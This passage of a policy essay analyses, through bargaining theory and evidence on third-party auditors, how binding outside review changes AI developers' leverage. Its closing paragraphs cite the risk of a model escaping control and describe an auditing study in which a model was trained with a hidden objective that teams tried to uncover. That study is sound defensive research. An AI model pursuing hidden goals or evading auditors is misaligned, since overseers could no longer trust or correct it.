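But customers must be able to see what the developer does. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that when others observe conduct only imperfectly, a party can't permanently maintain a reputation for behavior it would abandon if everyone knew its true interests. Requests to skip a review, and refusals of them, are usually private. A reviewer could make them more visible by publishing the number of releases that went ahead without a full review.

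It is also uncertain how much a company's conduct on one promise affects its reputation for keeping others. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a concession like Anthropic's loosening of its pause pledge would destroy the company's reputation. But real customers may reason that a company that revised its pause policy could still be strict about evaluators.

### When both sides have a reputation to protect

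The theory of reputation fits ordinary customers better than it fits governments. Other suppliers are watching a defence ministry, so it too may want to appear unwilling to back down. Kreps and Wilson compare the case where each side is uncertain about the other to a game of "chicken", in which each side holds out to see whether the other will give in first.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models how a reputation for refusing to concede affects bargaining. Each party demands a share of the surplus. With some probability, it will never accept less. Otherwise, it is flexible but pretends not to be. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each party waits for the other to concede.

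Suppose a developer and a ministry each demand 0.6 of a surplus of 1, and the deal loses value to each of them at a rate of 0.1, or about 10 percent, a month. Conceding now gives a party 0.4. Waiting costs it 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a month. If the other party concedes, it gets 0.6 and so gains 0.2. Waiting is therefore exactly as good as conceding when the other party concedes at a rate of 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 a month. In general, if the parties demand a₁ and a₂, and r₂ is the second party's discount rate, the first party concedes at the rate

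r₂(1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1)

The longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems that it is truly immovable. Suppose the ministry initially puts the probability that the developer is immovable at 0.1, and the developer puts the probability that the ministry is at 0.01. If each side conceded at a rate of 0.2 per month, the ministry would become certain after 11.5 months and the developer after 23. But both have to become certain at the same time, because if the ministry did so first, it would concede at once, and the developer would stop conceding shortly before then to wait for that concession.

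The ministry makes up the difference by conceding at the start with some probability. By a formula in Levin's (2006) lecture notes, also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, that probability is 1 − 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.9. If the ministry doesn't concede at the start, the developer now thinks it immovable with probability 0.1, and the two continue as equals.

A flexible developer can therefore expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a flexible ministry can expect 0.40. If each side had put the probability that the other was immovable at 0.01, both would have expected 0.40, and delay would have destroyed the remaining 0.20.

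An outside reviewer could help here. Suppose the reviewer publicly confirms that the developer cannot release a model without the reviewer's consent, and the ministry's estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The developer gains 0.18, all of it from avoiding delay, since the ministry gets 0.40 either way. Even a rise to 0.02 would bring the developer's payoff to 0.50. In Schelling's one-shot examples, by contrast, the committed party's gain comes out of the other party's share.

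A reviewer can also reduce the developer's leverage. If the reviewer's published contract lets the developer's managers waive the review whenever they like, the ministry knows that the developer is flexible. The developer then gains nothing by holding out, so it accepts 0.40 at once, which leaves the ministry with 0.60.

The developer can easily lose its advantage by demanding too much. If it demands 0.8 while the ministry still demands 0.6, the developer concedes at a rate of 0.05 and the ministry at 0.1. Each side's estimate of the probability that the other is immovable then takes 46 months to reach certainty, so the ministry has no reason to concede at the start. The developer's expected payoff falls from 0.58 to 0.40, even though the ministry's initial estimate is still ten times the developer's.

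Impatience can also erase the developer's advantage. If each side demands 0.6, and the deal loses value at a rate of 0.2 a month for the developer and 0.1 for the ministry, that advantage again falls to exactly zero. This is a realistic worry for a company whose model may be out of date in six months, but a ministry at war may be more impatient than the developer.

When both parties are almost certainly flexible and each can choose among many demands, Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears and the division depends on the parties' patience. Equally patient parties split the surplus evenly, as in Nash's solution, and a party that discounts twice as fast as the other gets a third of it. A reviewer who adds only a little credibility can therefore shift the outcome a lot, but how much depends on how credible the other side is.

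Abreu and Gul criticize earlier work for letting a marginal feature, slight impatience between offers, determine the whole outcome, but they admit that their own theory relies on slight irrationality in much the same way. Nobody can measure whether a ministry puts the chance that a developer will never back down at 0.01 or 0.1, so the model is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

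### When disclosure invites stricter terms

So far, the developer has gained when others learned more about it, but it can also lose if they use what they learn to set the next round's terms. In centrally planned economies, a factory that exceeded its target would receive a higher target the next year, so its managers had a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

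*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) models a planner who sets a reward for output without knowing how productive the firm is, then sets a new reward after seeing what the firm produces. A productive firm may imitate an unproductive one in the first period to get easier terms in the second.

A regulator of AI is in a similar position. Suppose a week of outside testing costs most developers 4 but costs an efficient one only 2. The regulator wants each developer to do as much testing as it can bear, which is 40 worth a year, but can't tell the two kinds apart. It requires 10 weeks from everybody so that the less efficient developers can stay in business, and the efficient one spends only 20.

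If the efficient developer lets a reviewer publish its costs, the regulator will require 20 weeks from it next year, and its spending will rise to 40. With one more year to come and a discount factor of 0.9, the developer loses 18 by disclosing. To make disclosure worthwhile, the regulator would have to offer something worth at least 18 this year, such as faster decisions. If the regulator could promise to leave the requirement at 10 weeks, almost any reward would be enough.

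The planner, too, would always do at least as well by committing in advance, because it could commit to whatever it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners seldom do. A planner is free to change its scheme, and its successor may not feel obliged to honor it. Long-term plans are expensive to design, and they must allow for information that the planner will receive later. These reasons also apply to AI regulation. The Congress elected in November can change the rules its predecessor told developers to expect, and few people would want a regulator to ignore evidence of a new danger.

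Without such a commitment, the planner may have to pay the firm more in the first period to get it to tell the truth. In some cases, the planner does best by setting first-period terms that only a productive firm will accept, even if it would want less productive firms to operate too in a one-off dealing. An AI regulator that followed this strategy might start with a demanding standard to see which developers could meet it, and drive out developers it would otherwise have kept.

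*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) studies a firm whose results depend on both its ability and its effort, neither of which the regulator can see. It finds that no first-period scheme makes all firms fully reveal their ability, so many behave alike and the regulator learns little. A developer bound to open-ended review has given up the protection of hiding its ability. If the reviewer reports that the developer could test for longer or monitor its models more closely at little expense, the developer cannot avoid stricter terms by appearing less capable.

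The ratchet effect is most plausible where the same regulator learns about a developer and sets the terms it must meet. Customers competing for a model are less able to ratchet up their demands, because a developer can refuse a customer who uses its openness against it and sell to another. A developer may also welcome stricter terms if they apply to its rivals too. The state transparency laws are weak evidence for the effect, since they did not obviously exploit what Anthropic's disclosures had revealed. Developers' insistence on redactions is consistent with the effect, but equally consistent with their stated worry about trade secrets.

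A narrower commitment can reduce the danger. A reviewer could confirm that a developer completed the promised tests without publishing what the tests cost or how much more the developer could have done. Rivals and customers would still learn about a breach, but the regulator would learn less about the developer's capacity. The regulator would object, since it may need that information to judge whether a stricter rule is affordable.

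### When the parties reopen the terms

A penalty that looks severe in advance may hurt both sides when the time comes to apply it. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* gives an example with an insurer and a firm. The contract keeps the firm's later employment inefficiently low in some circumstances to stop the firm from misrepresenting its situation. Once the firm's first-period choices have revealed that situation, both sides gain by dropping the restriction, but this removes the incentive that the restriction provided at the start.

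A developer's promise of review has the same weakness. Suppose its contract lets a customer cancel if the reviewer loses access. Cancelling would cost the developer 30 and the customer 10, because the customer relies on the model and would have to replace it. Once the developer has cut off the reviewer, the two can save a total of 40 by keeping the contract. If they split that saving evenly, the developer pays the customer 10. The penalty has fallen from 30 to 10, and a developer that expects this will be more willing to cut off the reviewer.

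Two developers who promise to stop cooperating forever after a breach may also renegotiate, since both would rather earn 3 a round than 1. Suppose they detect a breach after one round and resume cooperating after one round of mutual cheating. The cheater gains 2, then loses 2 a round later. Because later losses count for less, cheating is worthwhile however patient the developer is. With two rounds of punishment, the promise holds if the discount factor δ is at least 0.62.

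The injured developer has less reason to forgive early if it profits from the punishment. For example, the cheater could submit its next model to review while the injured developer skips its own. If the cheater earns nothing in that round, it loses 3, which is enough to deter it when δ is at least 0.67. The injured developer earns 5. This is a poor remedy for the public because it leads to a second unreviewed model. A cash payment would deter the cheater without that drawback, although antitrust authorities might look closely at payments between rivals.

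A developer may have a good reason to renegotiate, such as needing to release a repaired model quickly. A reviewer could discourage abuse by publishing each change of terms and the reason for it. Later customers could then judge whether the developer had kept to the purpose of its promise.

### When the parties can foresee a last round

The threat of future losses can't enforce a promise in the final round. If two developers know which round will be their last, both cheat in it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Selten's chain store paradox rests on the same argument.

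An uncertain end weakens the promise less than a known one. If dealings have a chance h of ending after each round, the parties act as if their discount factor were δ(1 − h) instead of δ. The table shows how large h can be before the promise fails for developers with δ = 0.9.

| Rounds before detection | Lowest discount factor that sustains the promise | Highest chance of ending after each round |
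|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 7% |

Detecting breaches quickly matters more when the parties are less sure of dealing with each other again. If each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, a promise holds when breaches are detected within two rounds but fails when detection takes four.

Repeated dealings might stop constraining an AI developer once it gains a decisive technical lead, for example by automating its own research. Its rivals could then no longer punish it by releasing models faster, and it might not need the regulator's goodwill either. Patell and Guest raise the same concern about states, which normally hold one another to their word because they will deal with each other again. A state with overwhelmingly powerful AI might no longer be constrained in this way, or might care less about how others treat it.

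The chance that one developer will gain a decisive lead weakens a promise to undergo review more than the chance that dealings will end for unrelated reasons. This is because a developer that breaks the promise and skips reviews moves faster, which may help it gain that lead.

Faster AI progress may also be making reviewers slower relative to the pace of new models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though with wide uncertainty, according to Zvi on his blog, thezvi. If a reviewer takes three months to expose a breach, the delay lasts one round when a new generation of models appears every three months, and two rounds when generations come twice as fast. The extra round matters if each generation brings its own chance of a decisive lead, but not if developers discount the future only because they want their money sooner, since the delay is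 still three months.

Whether a decisive lead is possible is disputed. Patell and Guest stress that it is far from clear for states, since a country would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which depends on many demanding technical conditions. A company can dominate a market without having to withstand nuclear retaliation, so the hurdle may be lower for developers. But Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that a lead may not last. A rival that expects to catch up within a year can still punish a broken promise then, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promises.

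Kreps and Wilson's result also implies that a known end need not destroy cooperation from the start. If rivals see even a small chance that a developer is truly bound, its reputation stays valuable until the last few encounters. But developers disagree about how many encounters remain. One that privately believes it is two model generations from automating its research may already be acting as though few remain, while its rivals and regulators still expect dozens.

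Developers can put up part of the penalty for a breach in advance, so that it no longer depends on later rounds. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a party hands over assets and forfeits them if it breaks its word. In the example with two developers, a deposit of more than 2 would deter cheating in an ordinary last round, provided that the holder learned of the breach and could keep the money. But the deposit would have to grow with the prize. No company could post enough to outweigh a permanent lead over all its competitors, and a developer that won such a lead might not care about losing the deposit.

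## Evidence from other negotiators and firms under outside oversight

The bargaining models assume that negotiators work out what a commitment is worth and act accordingly. Nobody has measured how binding review changes an AI developer's share of a deal, but researchers have studied student bargainers, diplomats and polluting factories under comparable constraints. These constraints usually helped them less than the models predict.

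### Negotiators watched by their own side

In *Looking Tough* (1979), the psychologists Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and Scott Britton tested what happens when the people a negotiator represents can watch the talks. Their subjects played buyers and sellers who could both do well by trading concessions. Surveillance led the negotiators to use more threats and other pressure tactics, and it reduced the two sides' combined earnings, however it affected each side's share.

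The experiment's subjects had reason to look tough because they represented constituents who wanted a good price. An embedded safety evaluator, by contrast, is more likely to think well of a developer that tells a regulator the truth about a dangerous model, so the evaluator's presence might encourage openness. Shareholders are more like the constituents. A newly listed company such as Anthropic has both evaluators and shareholders as audiences, and they may want opposite things from it.

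### Bargaining through agents

People who bargain face to face in the laboratory usually reach efficient deals, while real negotiations often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining Through Agents*, attribute the difference to the use of agents in most real bargaining. If this is right, a developer that negotiates through an agent with rigid instructions is more likely to end up with no deal, even if the agent wins a larger share of the deals it does reach.

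In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether the rules required a delegate or merely allowed one. Schelling's theory doesn't explain this, because the proposers weren't using the delegate to commit to anything. Perhaps responders were less inclined to punish a greedy offer when someone else delivered it.

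For responders, the result depended on what the proposer could see. Chlaß and Miettinen summarize the experiment as showing that a delegate benefits whoever sends him if the other side can see his incentives. When the proposer could not observe the delegation, the responder's share fell, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tougher offers. Katz's theory of secret contracts suggested that a hidden commitment might be worthless, but in this experiment it harmed the responder. Similarly, a developer that tells customers it must consult a reviewer but keeps the contract secret could lead them to assume that the reviewer is easy to satisfy.

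### How much a binding offer is worth

Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, measured both the share each negotiator received and how often pairs reached agreement. They recruited 172 people at Pennsylvania State University, mostly undergraduates in economics and business. Each pair played two department heads dividing a salary budget, usually worth about $32. The one who had done better on a general knowledge quiz could cite the precedent that high performers had received 75 percent in earlier years, while the other could argue for an even split.

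Some pairs bargained freely for up to ten minutes. Others did the same, but the high performer could make a final offer at any time and could not take it back. In the remaining pairs, the high performer made a single final offer and no one could send messages. If a pair failed to agree, both got nothing. The last column of the table includes these failures, with the share recorded as zero.

| Rules | High performer's average share in agreed deals | Pairs without a deal | Average share including failures |
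|---|---|---|---|
| Free bargaining | 55% | 1 of 29 | 53% |
| Free bargaining with optional final offer | 60% | 0 of 29 | 60% |
| Final offer only | 64% | 2 of 28 | 59% |

The option to commit added about 5 points in agreed deals. The stricter rules added another 4, but the two failures cancelled that gain. The first increase is statistically fragile because it only just passes a one-sided test. The second could be due to the ban on messages rather than the commitment, because both changed at once.

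Only three of the 29 high performers who had the option used it. The others still averaged 58 percent, so the option affected the talks even when no one used it. High performers opened by demanding a little over 70 percent, as before, but low performers' counter-offers now left them 54 percent on average, compared with 45 percent when they had no such option. A developer might similarly gain from a right to call in a reviewer with blocking power, even if it seldom did so.

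The precedent probably helped too. In an earlier ultimatum experiment by John List and Todd Cherry, proposers had also earned their position, but responders rejected between 31 and 44 percent of demands for more than half. In Bolton and Karagözoğlu's final-offer version, responders rejected only 7 percent. This fits Schelling's advice to take a stand on a principle. A developer that cites the 20-business-day standard that some evaluation groups have adopted may meet less resistance than one that chooses its own figure.

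A committed party can gain while taking almost nothing from the other side, as Chlaß and Miettinen found in an experiment where pairs divided 12 euros. The 288 participants each played 16 rounds, with a different partner every time. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that by the end, responders earned about 3.6 euros when they could not commit and 5.9 when they could, while proposers earned about 5.9 either way. Agreement was more than 20 percentage points more likely with commitment, so responders gained from deals that would otherwise have failed. Abreu and Gul's model allows for the same kind of gain.

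Nobody in that experiment could back down, but in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose how much they would lose by accepting less than their stated minimum. That loss determines the shares in Muthoo's model. Fewer than 40 percent chose a loss large enough to make the commitment fully credible, although proposers offered more to those who did. A further version of the experiment, in which responders knew the least the proposer would accept, gave little support to the idea that they were leaving room for a deal. Responders who disliked inequality were more likely to choose a partial commitment, so some may have been reluctant to corner another person. A company that makes a partly binding promise may also not have calculated how binding it should be.

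Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Steven Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's theory in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2015). They sometimes matched their subjects with computer players that never reduced their demands. The subjects imitated these players, as the theory predicts, evidently because they saw an advantage in appearing unable to concede. Conflicting demands led to delays, which reduced the amount left to share.

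### Diplomats with tied hands

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Robert Putnam, tested the idea of two-level games on international negotiations over arms, trade, human rights and other subjects. In the concluding chapter, Evans reports that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose, because they generally preferred to keep their freedom to maneuver, and that the tactic usually failed when they tried it. The editors chose the cases for what they could teach, so the book gives no reliable success rate, but its findings are a reason to be wary of generalizing from Carter's use of the Senate in the Panama talks. Carter also did not have to create his constraint, because the US Constitution already required the Senate's consent.

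John Odell's chapter compares two American trade threats of the mid-1980s. The United States got more from the European Community, in a dispute over grain exports, than from Brazil, in a dispute over computers. Odell traces part of the difference to support at home. American farm exporters backed the threat to Europe, while American companies with business in Brazil had reasons to oppose retaliation. A customer may similarly doubt a developer's commitment to review if they know that the developer's own sales staff want the release to go ahead.

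Quantitative studies of the European Union give more support to the view that constraints help negotiators. *In View of Ratification* (2002), by Simon Hug and Thomas König, compares the positions of the 15 governments that negotiated the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam with those of the domestic bodies that would have to approve it. The governments dropped proposals that might have endangered ratification, and governments that faced higher hurdles to ratification at home did better at removing proposals they disliked. *Bargaining Power at Europe's Intergovernmental Conferences* (2008), by Jonathan Slapin, finds that the ability to veto a change explained the outcome of the same conference better than a country's size did.

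Both results concern negotiations in which every government had to agree. Under that rule, the government that least wants change has the most power, because it loses least if the talks fail. An AI developer rarely has such a veto. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms, but the other governments at Amsterdam couldn't replace Denmark with a more agreeable country. In both studies, constrained governments also kept provisions out of a treaty, which is easier than getting them in. By analogy, a reviewer's veto would help a developer more in resisting an unwelcome clause than in winning a higher price. Because both studies concern a single conference, neither shows how often domestic constraints help.

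A ratification vote can also destroy an agreement. French and Dutch voters rejected the European Constitution in 2005, in referendums that neither country's constitution required. Negotiators later put most of its contents into the Treaty of Lisbon, which both countries approved through their parliaments. Changing who had to consent helped the negotiators save much of the deal. A developer's counterpart could similarly ask for a different reviewer.

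### Why credibility matters for leverage

Studies of companies under outside oversight rarely cover bargaining, but they do examine whether the oversight is honest and whether it changes what the company does. Both matter for leverage, because a review can improve a developer's terms only if the other side believes it.

Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 50 percent chance of being safe. If a reviewer clears every safe model but also 80 percent of unsafe ones, a favorable report raises the regulator's confidence in the model's safety from 50 to 56 percent, which hardly justifies a concession. If the reviewer clears only 10 percent of unsafe models, that confidence rises to 91 percent. A developer with a safe model therefore gains from a strict reviewer. A developer with an unsafe model prefers a lenient one, if the regulator can't tell which kind the developer has hired.

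### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of conduct on safety and pollution. For years, the programme did not require outside inspections or set explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

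Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions that more than 3,000 chemical facilities reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox conclude that industry self-regulation is difficult without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join and benefit from the programme's reputation.

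Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the emissions data don't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013. They found that members' plants increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants of non-members. This makes it unlikely that King and Lenox had overlooked an improvement.

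Responsible Care still seems to have done its members some good. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other companies' share prices after the programme began. If so, investors gave the industry some credit for a scheme that had not made its members cleaner. This is a problem for the argument that weak review cannot affect leverage, since the other party may not notice the weakness for years. It also supports the fear that a rival could copy Anthropic's promise and spend much less on keeping it.

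### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what makes outside auditors report honestly. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat had had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

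The scheme had formal safeguards. The board recertified each audit team every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had never taken. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely looked at them. The industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow them up. A clean plant gained nothing from an honest audit, because its report looked the same as a dirty plant's.

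The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from colleges that never audited such plants repeated 20 percent of these auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, these auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

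Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new rules cut such false readings by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the researchers found the improvement within these firms too. The same auditors were more honest when the plant was no longer their customer, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

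A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants reduced their emissions most. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have reason to skip it. Independent funding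 for AI reviewers may therefore not be enough by itself, because the developer could still pick a lenient one.

The experiment shows only that oversight can become credible enough for others to act on. It did not directly test leverage. The plants did not volunteer for the new rules, so they could not use them to signal good intentions, and the researchers did not study whether the cleaner plants then got better terms from the board.

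### What carries over to AI developers

In Gujarat, auditors' honesty depended on the terms of their work, and this is the finding that transfers best to AI. It is a reason to judge METR's reviews by their terms, which are narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Plants also responded to honest audits because the board could punish them. Developers today face no comparable penalty for an unfavorable report, so honest review alone may change their conduct less.

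Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms shared the work in two industrial regions, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. Only a few organizations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and each may expect to deal with the same few developers again. Choosing one of three reviewers by lot makes it harder for a developer to pick a lenient one, but a reviewer that has offended a developer could be assigned to it again a year later. There are also too few developers for a convincing experiment, since researchers would learn little from splitting five companies between the old system and a new one.

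The speed of AI development makes it harder to check a reviewer's work. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney ten days later and expect similar readings, but an AI developer may have changed the model or its safeguards by then. A second team that gets a different result can't tell whether the first was wrong. Developers could solve this by keeping an exact copy of every version a reviewer tests. The laboratory results are also a less reliable guide to a market where delay can make a product obsolete, because students who waited out the ten minutes were still dividing the same sum of money.

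A more serious difference is that AI reviewers depend on developers for access. A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, around 30 percent of the plants in the study submitted no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. AI developers can refuse a reviewer without breaking any law requiring outside evaluation, and the second team that checks the first would also need their permission. King and Lenox's findings suggest that membership of a voluntary scheme, such as the White House accord, is poor evidence of good conduct when members can set the terms of their own inspection.

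Finally, pollution is easier to measure than the most important AI risks. Laboratories can agree on the concentration of a chemical in wastewater, which is why the researchers could pay auditors for accuracy. No instrument measures the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, and if nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether a reviewer's estimate was right. Duflo and colleagues mention a possible workaround from a theoretical paper by David Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it.

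A version of this already exists for AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could use the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. A regulator could use planted flaws to estimate how much a reviewer is likely to miss with a given level of access. Such tests would reveal less about dangers that nobody has thought to plant.
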